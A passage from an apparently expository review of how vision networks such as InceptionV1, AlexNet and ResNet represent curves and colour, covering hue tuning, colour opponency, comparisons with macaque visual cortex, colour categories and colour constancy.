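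Bozoukov argues that similar features tend to recur in branches with the same filter size. Colour doesn't follow this pattern across the whole network, since the branch that specialises in colour has 5 × 5 filters in mixed3a and 1 × 1 filters in mixed4d. One possible reason is that a unit that detects grey next to colour has to compare neighbouring positions, while a unit that detects a single colour doesn't.

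### Seven kinds of evidence for a curve unit

The most thoroughly tested units in the series respond to curves. The group concentrated on unit 379 in mixed3b (3b:379), which responds to curves at one orientation and belongs to a family of ten. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed seven kinds of evidence for general use, four concerning a unit's responses to images and three concerning its weights. The curve study shows how much work it takes to apply them.

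Images generated for unit 3b:379 always contained curves, even when a diversity term was used to make them differ. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so someone who saw only these might have called it a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each mixed3a unit's response by its weight into 3b:379, which shows how much each earlier unit contributed. The contributions came from curves in the photographs.

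One researcher then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each range of activity, because a purely random sample would have included hardly any strong responses. There were four labels:

- a curve close to the unit's preferred orientation
- an imperfect curve, for instance one that was too flat or slightly off-angle
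- an unrelated image
- a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

The labels matched the responses well. Strong responses came from good curves and weaker ones mostly from imperfect curves. Curves at the wrong orientation made the unit's sum most negative.

However, 3b:379 is active in only about 11% of cases and rarely responds strongly. Most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak response or none, because such responses are far more common. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and did not publish a precision–recall curve, which would have shown how many curves the unit misses. Gale and colleagues' objection about object detectors therefore remains partly unanswered for this unit.

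Instead, the group measured what share of the unit's total activity comes from curves, which gives more weight to strong responses. For example, if a unit's activation is 0 on 89 patches, 1 on ten patches and 10 on one patch, the strongest response supplies half of the total of 20. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activity of 3b:379.

The remaining 45% is a large share for a unit called a curve detector. The researchers attribute it to noisy images and to faint curves that the labeller missed, which they found by tracing the contributions of mixed3a units. This is plausible, but they used the network's own activity to correct the human labels meant to test it. Labels from several people would have been more independent.

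Artificial images gave clearer results because the researchers could choose exactly what to draw. Simple drawings of curves raised the unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The unit tolerated a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. Sharp angles activated it less than curves did, and its response rose as the corners became rounder. However, some barely visible changes to a curve altered the response dramatically.

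In a test called joint tuning, the group rotated photographs that activated one curve unit and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response formed a bell curve around its preferred angle, and as one unit stopped responding, another started.

The weights were consistent with the other evidence. Earlier curve units with a similar orientation excite a mixed3b curve unit at points along the curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The curve units feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built their own curve detectors with weights set by hand, and these approximated the learned units on artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main mechanism, though it doesn't establish that the detectors would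 match the learned units on photographs.

In the curve study, the units also responded in largely the same way to curves drawn in different colours, even though the images generated for these units show vivid, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve. Vivid hues in a generated image therefore do not establish that a unit responds to particular colours.

The circuit from contrast units to line units probably explains this. Curve units receive input from line units, which respond more strongly to a change of colour across the line, whatever the two hues are. Almost any strong contrast would therefore add a little to the response, and optimisation exaggerates such small effects. It would be wrong to name the unit after the colours in its picture, although it does respond slightly more strongly when there is some change of colour.

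### A feature without an everyday name

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that detect a less obvious feature than curves. They respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. People can easily notice this difference in a photograph, but English has no ordinary word for it.

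The researchers tested this family of units with generated images, photographs and artificial patterns that varied in orientation and in the difference between the two sides. They then traced the weights and found that one group of conv2d2 units responds to fine detail and another to coarse detail. Each mixed3a unit in the family combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement. The family seems mainly to help find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 mixed3b units most strongly connected to it help detect boundaries, and units in that layer often respond regardless of which side has the finer texture.

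Similar units appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported cells in mice with a comparable division between fine and coarse patterns.

Generated images for these units also contain misleading colours, with only greens and magentas on the finely textured side. The cause here may be a weak preference for bright green and magenta among the conv2d2 units that respond to fine detail. Strong colours in a generated image can thus come from either a general preference for contrast or a slight preference for specific hues, and the image alone doesn't show which.

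### How much testing the colour families received

The colour families have far less evidence behind them than the curve units, as the table shows.

| Kind of evidence | Curve units in mixed3b | Colour families |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Made with and without a diversity term | Used to sort units into families |
| Photographs | Sampled from all levels of response; more than 800 labelled by hand | Used to sort units into families |
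| Artificial images | Orientation, radius, colour and sharpness of angles varied | No tests reported |
| Joint tuning | Photographs rotated while the whole family was recorded | No equivalent test with shifted hues reported |
| Weights into the units | Traced in detail | Traced for selected units |
| Weights out of the units | Traced to circles, spirals and other shapes | Traced to centre-surround and line units |
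| Weights set by hand | Compared with the real units on artificial curves | No attempt reported |

The researchers call their families of units ad hoc. They suspect that some are real, but describe others as categories of convenience or ones in which they have little confidence. They gave many units in the survey only a few minutes of attention, while the curve study took months instead of the week they had expected.

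Olah and colleagues tested the idea of families in another way, but only for rotation. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly because nobody had tuned it, but it still developed families for curves, object boundaries and parted fur like those in InceptionV1. The researchers had identified these families before they trained the new network, so the result was a successful prediction. The corresponding test for colour would be to train a network with built-in hue copies.

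The weaker evidence matters less in conv2d0, where the weights apply directly to red, green and blue values and so show which colours each unit favours. In later layers, it's harder to be sure that a unit called "green–purple centre-surround" responds to nothing else, or that its response falls off evenly as the hues change. A simple test, missing from the studies, would be to take photographs that activate one member of a hue family, shift their hues in small steps, and check whether the next member then responds more strongly.

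### Gaps in the families

Sorting units one at a time can also miss features that several units carry together. The survey could not classify unit 44 in conv2d1, for example. Gorton found that it contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A list of colour units would leave it out, even though it carries some colour information.

The curve family is also incomplete, with gaps between the preferred orientations of its ten units. Gorton found autoencoder features that fill several of these gaps. Another unit, 3b:359, responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly a fault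 of the method.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the individual curve features are fragments of something continuous. They looked for groups of directions in a layer's activity instead of single directions. One group of 16 directions was active for curves at every orientation. When the researchers rotated an artificial curve through a full circle, the group's activity traced a closed loop.

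They then broke the loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. The first wave distinguishes every orientation, while the second has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. On this account, the ten curve units each take a local reading of a smoothly varying quantity, like thermometers placed around a room.

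This leaves the earlier measurements of 3b:379 intact but affects how to interpret a family. Hue is circular, like orientation, so the members of a hue family could also be samples from one continuous representation. If they are, the number of units in the family would be weak evidence of how many hues the layer can tell apart.

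## Measuring colour tuning and comparing it with cells in the primate brain

A hue tuning curve, like those Engilberge and colleagues plotted, shows a unit's preferred hue and how sharply its response falls off around that hue. With a few further measurements, the curve also shows whether the unit is colour-opponent, so researchers can compare networks with recordings from monkeys.

### Measuring a hue tuning curve

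Physiologists usually vary only hue. For example, Conway, Bartsch and Butts, in *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1*, flashed coloured discs that differed in hue but had the same saturation and luminance. Network studies often use HSL instead, which describes red, green and blue pixel values by hue, saturation and lightness. But colours with the same HSL lightness can differ greatly in luminance. At full saturation and a lightness of 0.5, yellow is (1, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1), and on a standard display the yellow has about 13 times the luminance of the blue. A unit that responds only to luminance would therefore respond most to yellow and look like a yellow detector.

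A colour space based on cone signals avoids this problem. The experimenter estimates L, M and S cone responses from the pixel values and uses them to define three axes. One runs from reddish to cyan (L against M), one from lavender to lime (high to low S), and one from dark to light. Hue is the angle θ around grey in the plane of the first two axes, where luminance is constant. The cone responses are only estimates because photographs from the web rarely include the calibration data needed to recover the original light.

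The measurement has four steps:

1. Show the unit a mid-grey image and record its response as the baseline, R₀.
2. Show it hues at regular intervals around the circle, all at the same luminance and the same distance from grey.
3. Record the weighted sum before rectification, because a rectified response of 0 can't fall any further.
4. Fit the curve R(θ) = R₀ + A cos(θ − θ₀), where A is the strength of the tuning and θ₀ is the preferred hue.

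A unit that only adds weighted cone signals will follow this curve exactly. A narrower peak means the unit combines the signals non-linearly.

### Non-opponent, single-opponent and double-opponent units

Suppose a small disc in the centre of a unit's receptive field changes the unit's response by +8 when reddish, −8 when cyan, +6 when lavender and −6 when lime. The tuning strength is then √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the preferred hue is about 37 degrees, between reddish and lavender.

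This unit is opponent if different cone types change its response in opposite directions, which the hue curve alone can't show. Some hues raise the response and others lower it, but that is true of any cosine curve around grey.

Measuring the response to a lighter grey disc settles the question. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that luminance depends equally on L and M. The reddish disc raises L by 1 and lowers M by 1, the lavender disc raises S by 1, and the lighter grey disc raises all three by 1. If the unit's weights for the three cone types are l, m and s, then

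l − m = 8, s = 6, and l + m + s = the response to lighter grey

If lighter grey raises the response by 6, the L, M and S weights are 4, −4 and 6. L and S excite the unit and M inhibits it, so it is opponent. If lighter grey raises the response by 22, the weights are 12, 4 and 6. All three cone types then excite the unit, so it is non-opponent, even though its hue curve is the same.

For an opponent unit, the experimenter next shows the same hues in the area around the centre. There are three main classes:

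- A non-opponent unit has colour inputs that all excite it or all inhibit it.
- A single-opponent unit has colour inputs of opposite sign, but the signs don't reverse across its receptive field. It responds well to a uniform field of colour.
- A double-opponent unit has colour inputs of opposite sign, and the signs reverse from one part of its receptive field to another. It responds strongly to coloured patterns but weakly or not at all to uniform colour.

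If colours in the surrounding area have no effect on the opponent unit in the example, it is single-opponent, and a uniform field of its preferred hue raises its response by 10. If the surround has a tuning strength of 9 and prefers the opposite hue, the unit is double-opponent. The uniform field then raises the response by 10 − 9 = 1, and a spot of the preferred hue on a background of the opposite hue raises it by 10 + 9 = 19.

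Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, automated a version of this classification. They measured each unit's response to uniform images of every whole-number HSL hue, and to greyscale gratings at various angles, frequencies and phases. A unit is hue-opponent if some hues raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below, and spatially opponent if some gratings raise it and others lower it in the same way. A unit that is both is double-opponent.

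Harris and colleagues used the response to a black image as their baseline. Black has an advantage over grey because a unit that adds up weighted colour values can respond both above and below a black baseline only if its weights differ in sign. But the test can miss a perfect double-opponent unit. It would class the earlier two-column filter for green beside purple as unresponsive, because the filter's weights cancel to give 0 for any uniform colour and any greyscale grating. Real filters seldom balance this exactly, and because the test has no tolerance, the slightest imbalance makes a unit count as opponent. The test therefore doesn't measure how strongly opponent a unit is.

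The curves can still correct a mistaken impression from a picture. Harris and colleagues computed an approximate receptive field for each of four units in one small network. One unit responded above baseline to every hue and every grating, with a peak at blue, so it was non-opponent, although its receptive field looked as if it compared a central spot with a differently coloured surround. The other three looked like greyscale edge filters but were double-opponent.

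### Colour tuning in AlexNet and VGG

*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2018) measured colour tuning throughout AlexNet. Flachot's doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), gives further details. The researchers trained 34 copies of the network and added an existing one, giving 35 copies with 96 first-layer filters each. Their colour axes were the principal components of the training pixels (the uncorrelated directions in which the pixel colours vary), not cone signals.

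For each filter, Flachot and Gegenfurtner calculated a preferred hue and an elevation, which is 0 degrees for a filter sensitive only to colour and 90 degrees for one sensitive only to luminance. The filters formed two groups of roughly equal size, one mainly sensitive to colour and the other mainly to luminance. The preferred hues of the colour filters clustered around two perpendicular axes, which they compared with the two colour axes of cells in the thalamus, which contains the lateral geniculate nucleus. But the clusters were broad and became visible only when they pooled the filters from all 35 networks. In a single AlexNet, the preferred hues are scattered around the hue circle.

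AlexNet's early layers are known to split into a colour half and a luminance half, and this split was stronger than chance would explain in 32 of the 35 copies. Copies with a stronger split tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all the copies, so any benefit was tiny.

Studies disagree about colour responses in deeper layers, largely because they used different stimuli and measures. The 2018 paper reports that units in higher layers respond less to colour on average than units in earlier layers. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The 2018 study used coloured discs on a grey background, and deep units respond weakly to discs of any kind because they need more complex patterns. According to Flachot, the last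 convolutional layer in the 2018 study did show a marked increase in its response to coloured stimuli relative to grey ones.

Suppose an early unit has a response of 10 to coloured discs and 8 to grey ones, while a deep unit has responses of 1.5 and 0.5. The deep unit responds less to colour than the early unit does, but its ratio of colour response to grey response is higher, at 3 rather than 1.25.

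For the second study, Flachot and Gegenfurtner used a more suitable stimulus for each unit. They searched the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs for the patch that activated the unit most strongly, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the patch into segments of similar colour. They then changed the hue and chroma (colourfulness) of one segment at a time but kept the pattern of light and dark, so the unit's preferred shape was always present. However, because no other patch produced a higher response, most changes to this one are likely to lower the response, which could make the unit seem more selective for colour than it is with ordinary photographs.

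Units combined colours differently at different depths. In the first layer of the VGG networks, units mostly preferred a single hue across their whole receptive field. Double-opponent units were common in AlexNet's first layer and VGG's fourth. Flachot attributes this to the size of the area the filters cover, since double-opponent units appear once it is around 10 pixels wide. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, but VGG's are only 3, which leaves little room to compare regions. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, also report double-opponent colour units in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so these units are not limited to the older networks.

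Deeper units had more varied tuning, with preferences for up to three hues in different segments. Some responded to two hues in the same segment, usually from opposite sides of the hue circle. This is not opponency in the physiological sense, because calling a unit opponent requires evidence that some colour inhibits it. Harris and colleagues, discussing similar units in another network, point out that a unit excited by two opposite colours may not distinguish between them at all.

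Changes in hue generally affected the units more than changes in chroma did. A segment with the wrong hue was likely to produce a weaker response than a grey segment. The networks' accuracy followed the same pattern. It was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original, and was then worse than for greyscale images. Flachot cites similar results in people, who take longer to recognise wrongly coloured scenes than grey ones.

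But the range of preferred hues narrows with depth in the networks and widens along the macaque visual pathway. In all three networks, early units preferred a wide range of hues, while deep units mainly preferred hues along a blue–orange axis. In the macaque, the preferred hues of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus cluster around two colour axes. Cells in V1 prefer a wider range of hues, and those in V2, the next cortical area, show no favoured axis. This mismatch is serious because a model of the visual pathway ought to reproduce how the colour code changes from stage to stage.

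The colours in the training photographs might explain the narrowing. The conference abstract *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that the colours of objects in several image databases were overwhelmingly orangish. Deep units that help to identify objects might therefore specialise in the colours that objects usually have. This could be tested directly by rotating every hue in the training photographs and seeing whether the blue–orange axis rotates too.

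### Networks with a narrow early layer

The optic nerve has a limited number of fibres to carry signals from the retina to the brain. Using greyscale images, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) imitated this constraint by giving a network very few units in its second layer, and found that centre-surround units developed there. In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), Harris, Mihai and Hare extended the experiment to colour and found both single- and double-opponent units. Their 2020 study examined the effect in much more detail.

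The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The second layer, or bottleneck, had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units, and zero to four more convolutional layers followed it. There were ten copies of each combination, for a total of 300 networks.

As the bottleneck narrowed, the share of hue-opponent units in it rose to nearly 100%, and most of these were also spatially opponent. Hue-opponent units were less common in the layer immediately after a narrow bottleneck, then more common again in the next layer. Harris and colleagues found no such organisation in networks with wide bottlenecks.

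The width also affected which colours opposed each other. Green against magenta was the main axis overall. Units in narrow bottlenecks mostly had their highest and lowest responses at hues where each of the red, green and blue values is either 0 or at its maximum, so they were comparing the input channels in a simple way. Deep networks with narrow bottlenecks also had more units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green. Wide bottlenecks contained more complex units, some of which preferred orange-red or cyan-blue. A narrow early layer therefore makes a network more like the retina, in that most of its units are opponent, but these units compare a camera's colour channels rather than cone signals.

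Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with altered images and other datasets.

| Training images | Effect on colour opponency |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with the colour channels shuffled at random | Most of it disappears, while spatial opponency remains |
| CIFAR-10 with every hue rotated by 90 degrees | It remains; the orange-red preference rotates by 90 degrees, but most units still prefer extreme channel values |
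| CIFAR-10 in CIELAB, a space with lightness, green–red and blue–yellow channels | Nearly the same distribution across layers; most units now prefer green or blue |
| Photographs of house numbers | Less common, and only slightly more so in narrow bottlenecks |
| ImageNet | More common in narrow bottlenecks, but with only partial organisation across layers |
| Photographs of six kinds of scene | Much more common than with ImageNet; organised by layer only with a one-unit bottleneck |

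The rotated hues separate two influences on colour tuning. The preference for extreme channel values comes from the input format, while the preference for orange-red follows the colours in the photographs. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because those networks classified only 5–20% of images correctly.

Networks with random weights had no opponent units, which Harris and colleagues take as evidence that training creates them. This control would be uninformative if the biases started at zero, a common choice, because every unit would then respond to the black image with exactly 0, and a rectified response can't fall below that. Another control, which used random weights with the same mean and variance as those of a trained network, produced some opponent units but not the organisation across layers. The organisation is therefore better evidence of learning than the presence of opponent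 units.

### Comparisons with cells in V1 and V4

AlexNet's division into colour filters and luminance filters doesn't match V1 very well. *The spatial transformation of color in the primary visual cortex* (2001) compared how macaque V1 cells responded to changes in luminance and to coloured patterns of constant luminance. Many cells responded strongly to both, others preferred luminance, and only a few preferred colour. In AlexNet's first layer, by contrast, about half the filters respond mainly to colour. The exact share depends on how researchers scale colour differences against luminance differences, but V1 clearly has many cells that respond to both.

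Most hue-opponent units in the bottleneck networks are also spatially opponent, which agrees with recordings from V1. But the layer after a narrow bottleneck, which is supposed to correspond to early visual cortex, contains many units tuned to colour without being opponent. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconsistent with evidence from V1, and note that their model is highly simplified and leaves out the lateral geniculate nucleus.

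The second layer of some object classifiers matches V1 cells more closely. In *Color and luminance processing in V1 complex cells and artificial neural networks*, Bun and Horwitz (2023) looked for units that behave like V1 complex cells, which respond to stripes at a preferred orientation wherever the light and dark stripes fall. Of the second-layer units that did, some were tuned to a non-linear combination of colour and luminance, others to luminance alone, and very few to colour alone. They found a similar distribution in published recordings of V1 complex cells.

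They suggest that such a combination helps with recognising objects because colour and luminance often change together at an object's boundary. The light side of a boundary can become the dark side when the illumination changes, so a unit that responds in either case is useful. This explanation is plausible but speculative, and the comparison between the network and the cells relies on a literature review. Showing both the same stimuli would be a stronger test.

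There is less evidence on how individual units compare with V4 cells. Flachot and Gegenfurtner note that the last convolutional layer is highly sensitive to colour, as are V4 and neighbouring areas, but this similarity concerns the layer's overall responsiveness, not the hue tuning of its units. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* compares AlexNet units with V4 cells, but for their responses to shape, not colour.

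Recent work on V4 often uses a digital twin, a network fitted to predict how recorded cells would respond to any image. In *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a twin based on recordings from three macaques. The twin accepts colour images, but they used it to measure preferences for shape, texture and solid-looking surfaces, so their results include no hue tuning curves to compare with a classifier's.

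Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins to produce written descriptions of 438 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells. For each cell, the twin predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images. A language model then summarised captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses, and an image generator made new pictures from the summary. For 96.1% of the V4 cells, the best new picture, after adjustments to position, size and rotation, exceeded the 95th percentile of the cell's predicted responses to natural images. Random photographs with the same adjustments did so for 8.8%.

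The V1 recordings used greyscale images, so they can't show hue tuning. The V4 recordings used colour images, and many of the descriptions combine colour with form and texture, but the test doesn't show whether the colour in a description is necessary to activate the cell. A picture of a glossy orange disc could strongly activate a cell that responds to glossy discs of any colour. Lad and colleagues describe one cell that responded to eye-like shapes regardless of the background colour, and the generated pictures didn't fully capture this tolerance. Recolouring the pictures would be an easy way to check each description.

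Lad and colleagues tested the new pictures only on the digital twins, not on the monkeys, which is another reason for caution. The V4 twin is also built on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so any resemblance between its units and those of an ImageNet classifier might come from the shared network.

### Natural images and object labels

Flachot concludes that recognising natural objects and their surface colours largely shaped human colour vision. Training a network to recognise objects is sufficient to produce several features of primate colour processing. This result does not show that such training is necessary, because some of these features might appear in any system that represents natural images efficiently.

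Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, provide strong evidence for this alternative. They simulated cone responses to more than 225 million pixels from 503 calibrated photographs and treated each pixel as a separate sample. The analysis used no object labels or shape information, yet the principal components were almost the same as the axes of early primate vision. The first added the L, M and S signals, the second compared S with L and M, and the third compared L with M. Correlations between cone signals are therefore enough to produce such axes, so the two colour axes in AlexNet's first layer are weak evidence that object recognition shaped primate colour vision.

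Belsten and colleagues then looked for structure that principal components miss. After rescaling the axes to equal variance, they found that strong colours were more common than a bell-shaped distribution would predict, and more common in some directions than in the opposite ones. They fitted a sparse coding model, which represents each colour x as a sum of a few basis colours aᵢ in amounts sᵢ that can't be negative. The model minimises

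E = ½‖x − Σ aᵢsᵢ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using large amounts of the basis colours. With six basis colours, the model learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white.

The penalty also explains why opposite colours exclude each other in this model. If red and green point in exactly opposite directions, one unit of red gives the same result as 1.5 units of red plus 0.5 of green, but the combination incurs twice the penalty. The model therefore avoids using both, which produces a kind of opponency without any need to recognise objects.

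However, the statistics of single pixels contain no spatial information, so they can't explain double-opponent units, which compare neighbouring regions. These units could still arise from the spatial structure of natural images, without object labels. The peak of colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer is more likely to depend on the task, because that layer combines colour with complex shapes shortly before the network classifies the object.

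Harris and colleagues' experiments can't fully separate the two explanations. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers had fewer colour-opponent units than those trained on CIFAR-10, but both the images and the task were different. Shuffling the colour channels made colour less useful for classification, but it also changed the statistics of the images. The study of Planckian jitter comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because its networks all started from the same photographs and only those trained to ignore hue lost most of their deep colour units. How a network is trained to use colour evidently affects how much colour information remains in its deep layers.

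## Comparing the network's colours with human colour perception

A tuning curve describes one unit, but much of colour perception depends on how colours relate to each other: which ones look alike, where green ends and blue begins, and whether a surface seems to keep its colour when the light changes. Researchers look for these relations in a network by presenting many colours and comparing the responses of a whole layer. The results depend heavily on the network's training task and on the human data chosen for comparison.

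### Colour categories in a network trained on objects

Hue changes continuously around the colour circle, but people divide it into categories. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a network trained to name objects does something similar, using a method adapted from an experiment on pigeons. The experimenters trained the pigeons to match a few sample colours, then showed them new hues to find where they switched from one match to another. The birds switched at similar hues even when they had been trained on different samples.

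The network version has four steps:

1. Take ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and keep all its weights except those of the output layer. Replace that layer with a new one that has between four and nine classes.
2. Train the new layer to distinguish the same number of narrow, evenly spaced bands of hue. Each training image shows the word "color" in a single hue on a grey background.
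3. Test the network on 100 hues around the whole circle, with 60 images of each, and note the most frequent answer for each hue. A border lies wherever the answer changes.
4. Shift all the bands slightly and start again with a fresh output layer.

Using 150 positions for each number of classes produced 900 output layers. Suppose two neighbouring bands lie around 180 and 240 degrees. If the network represents hue continuously, the border between them should fall near 210 degrees, and shifting both bands by 20 degrees should move it to about 230. If the network has a category border at 215 degrees, its answer should change near 215 both before and after the shift.

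Many borders stayed roughly in place. Across all the runs, they clustered at seven hues, dividing the hue circle into seven categories. To judge how categorical the network's colours were, the researchers measured how far they had to shift the results of one run to match those of another. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation in which the borders moved along with the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the network's colours are only partly categorical.

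A separate search found nearly the same borders. It started from 100 random sets of seven borders and favoured those that made a colour classification task quick to learn, since hues from one category should be easier to put in a single class than hues from two. In another test, the researchers trained an output layer on drawings of 14 kinds of object, each filled with hues from one narrow band, and then recoloured the drawings. Accuracy stayed high when the new hue was in the same category as the training band, and in most cases fell steeply when it was not.

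For comparison with the network, ten people (including two co-authors of the study) each completed 1,225 trials, matching a coloured ring to one of seven discs. As in the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in green. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the network's category borders largely agree with those of the participants. However, the participants didn't name colours, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the network with colour terms. English has six basic terms for hues on this circle: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. The network also separates turquoise from green and blue. Its border between green and turquoise is poorly defined, and people also vary most at this border.

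### Where the borders come from

The researchers repeated the experiment with other images, networks and training tasks.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Grey words and backgrounds of varying brightness added | Similar borders, some slightly shifted |
| Hues from a circle with a constant sum of red, green and blue | Noisier borders; the original ones return when brightness also varies |
| Deeper ResNets | Similar borders, with an occasional one added or missing |
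| AlexNet, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), MobileNet V2, DenseNet | Broadly similar categories |
| VGG-19 | No comparable division of the hue circle |
| Every training image given a random shift of hue | No orderly representation of hue |
| Random weights, without training | Hues roughly in order, but with much noise |
| Same photographs, trained to separate natural from man-made scenes | Some stable borders, but unlike human categories |

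Much of the division probably comes from the photographs. When de Vries and colleagues sorted the vivid hues in ImageNet into seven clusters, many of the boundaries fell near the network's borders. Similar borders also appeared in the first part of the network, before it could have recognised any object. Yet the scene-trained network, which was trained on the same photographs, divided the hues differently, so the task seems to affect whether the division survives to the last layer. However, the scene task has two classes and the object task has 1,000, and a network that has to separate only two classes can discard far more information of every kind. This difference weakens the evidence that objects play a special role.

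A broader comparison of tasks supports this doubt. In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) tested 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same pictures for different tasks. For each network, a simple classifier learned to pick the odd image out of four by its colour. It then received two images of a test colour and one each of two standard colours, such as a typical green and a typical blue. If it picked green as the odd one out, the test colour counted as blue. Repeating this for all pairs of eight standard colours gave each test colour a category, which Akbarinia compared with published human categories for 209 colour samples.

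The best network agreed with people on 82% of the samples and the worst on 16%. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes did well, as did some trained to find edges in three dimensions. Those trained to find two-dimensional edges were near chance. Human-like colour categories can therefore emerge without training on object recognition, but the training task must be one for which they are useful.

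Simple distance between pixel values accounts for many of the matches between the networks and people. Assigning each sample to the nearest standard colour in red, green and blue values agreed with people 68% of the time, the same rate as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network reached 76%. When Akbarinia counted only high-confidence answers, the score for pixel distance dropped to a third, while the networks' scores barely changed. This suggests that the networks separate the categories more decisively, but it doesn't show that ResNet-50's category borders are closer to people's than those based on pixel distance.

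CLIP, which matches pictures with text, reached 89% when Akbarinia tested its image layers and 95% when the test also used its text. Akbarinia attributes the improvement to language, although CLIP also learned from different pictures. *Alignment and Refinement*, a conference abstract by Gokan and Shapiro (2026) covering 21 networks, reports that language amplifies minor distinctions already present in networks without it rather than creating new categories.

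The studies differ on where the categories arise. De Vries and colleagues found similar borders from the first part of ResNet-18 onwards, whereas Akbarinia found no human-like categories in first layers and the best match in middle ones. The tests measure different things, since a layer can have stable borders where people have none. Gokan and Shapiro describe something like this in the first layers of most of their networks, which had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow.

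### Networks trained for colour constancy

Colour categories are of limited use if a change in lighting moves a surface from one category to another. The hand-worked green filter had this problem, since its response to the same grass depended on the lighting. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) trained networks to overcome it.

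Each image showed a simple computer-rendered room with six coloured patches on the back wall and an object floating in front. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surface colours from the Munsell system, a set of standard colour samples chosen so that neighbouring samples look about equally different. The light had one of 279 natural spectra, and the images recorded estimated cone responses instead of red, green and blue values. The network had to identify the object's surface colour.

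DeepCC, a small network with three convolutional layers, was trained under all the lights. It correctly identified 76% of surfaces in new images, compared with 0.06% by guessing. Deep65, which has the same architecture, was trained under a single daylight spectrum and reached 86% under that light. When the researchers tested both networks under four new lights, using 330 of the surface colours, median accuracy across colours was 80% for DeepCC and zero for Deep65.

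Accuracy treats a near miss and a wild guess alike, so they also calculated a colour constancy index:

CCI = 1 − (distance between the chosen and correct colours) / (shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts a surface's colour by 10 units and the network picks a colour 2 units from the right one, the colour constancy index is 0.8. The index is about 0 if the network does not compensate for the light at all, and negative if its error is larger than the shift. DeepCC scored above 0.83 on three quarters of the images, which is at the upper end of human results. Its average was 0.96 under yellowish light and 0.82 under reddish light. People also seem to compensate better for changes between blue and yellow, the direction in which daylight mostly varies.

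The network relied on the surroundings to do this. When the researchers pasted the object into a room under a different light, the network's median accuracy fell to zero. People would probably fail too, because the room gives false information about the light on the object.

To examine how DeepCC arranged colours internally, Flachot and colleagues measured how much each layer's activity differed between each pair of surface colours. They placed the colours in a three-dimensional space that preserved these differences as well as possible, then rotated and aligned this space with human colour spaces. In DeepCC's first fully connected layer, the fit accounted for 91% of the variance in the Munsell system and 88% in CIELAB. Hues formed an almost perfect circle. Training did not require this, because it penalised confusing two similar reds just as much as confusing red with green.

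The task did not require human-like colour dimensions. ResNet-50, VGG-11, MobileNet and a small custom ResNet all identified surfaces more accurately than DeepCC, with median accuracies of 100% in the normal room, yet none of their layers fitted CIELAB better than 53%. A researcher could not tell from their answers alone that they arranged colours so differently.

These networks were trained to identify surface colour, whereas an object classifier keeps colour information only if it helps to separate the classes. It might treat two greens alike because no object name depends on the difference. Colour constancy is also less useful to it, since the cameras that took the ImageNet photographs had presumably corrected for much of the lighting. DeepCC therefore shows that a human-like colour space can develop when a network is trained to identify colour, but it provides little evidence about whether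 one develops in AlexNet or InceptionV1.

### Similarity judgements and just-noticeable differences

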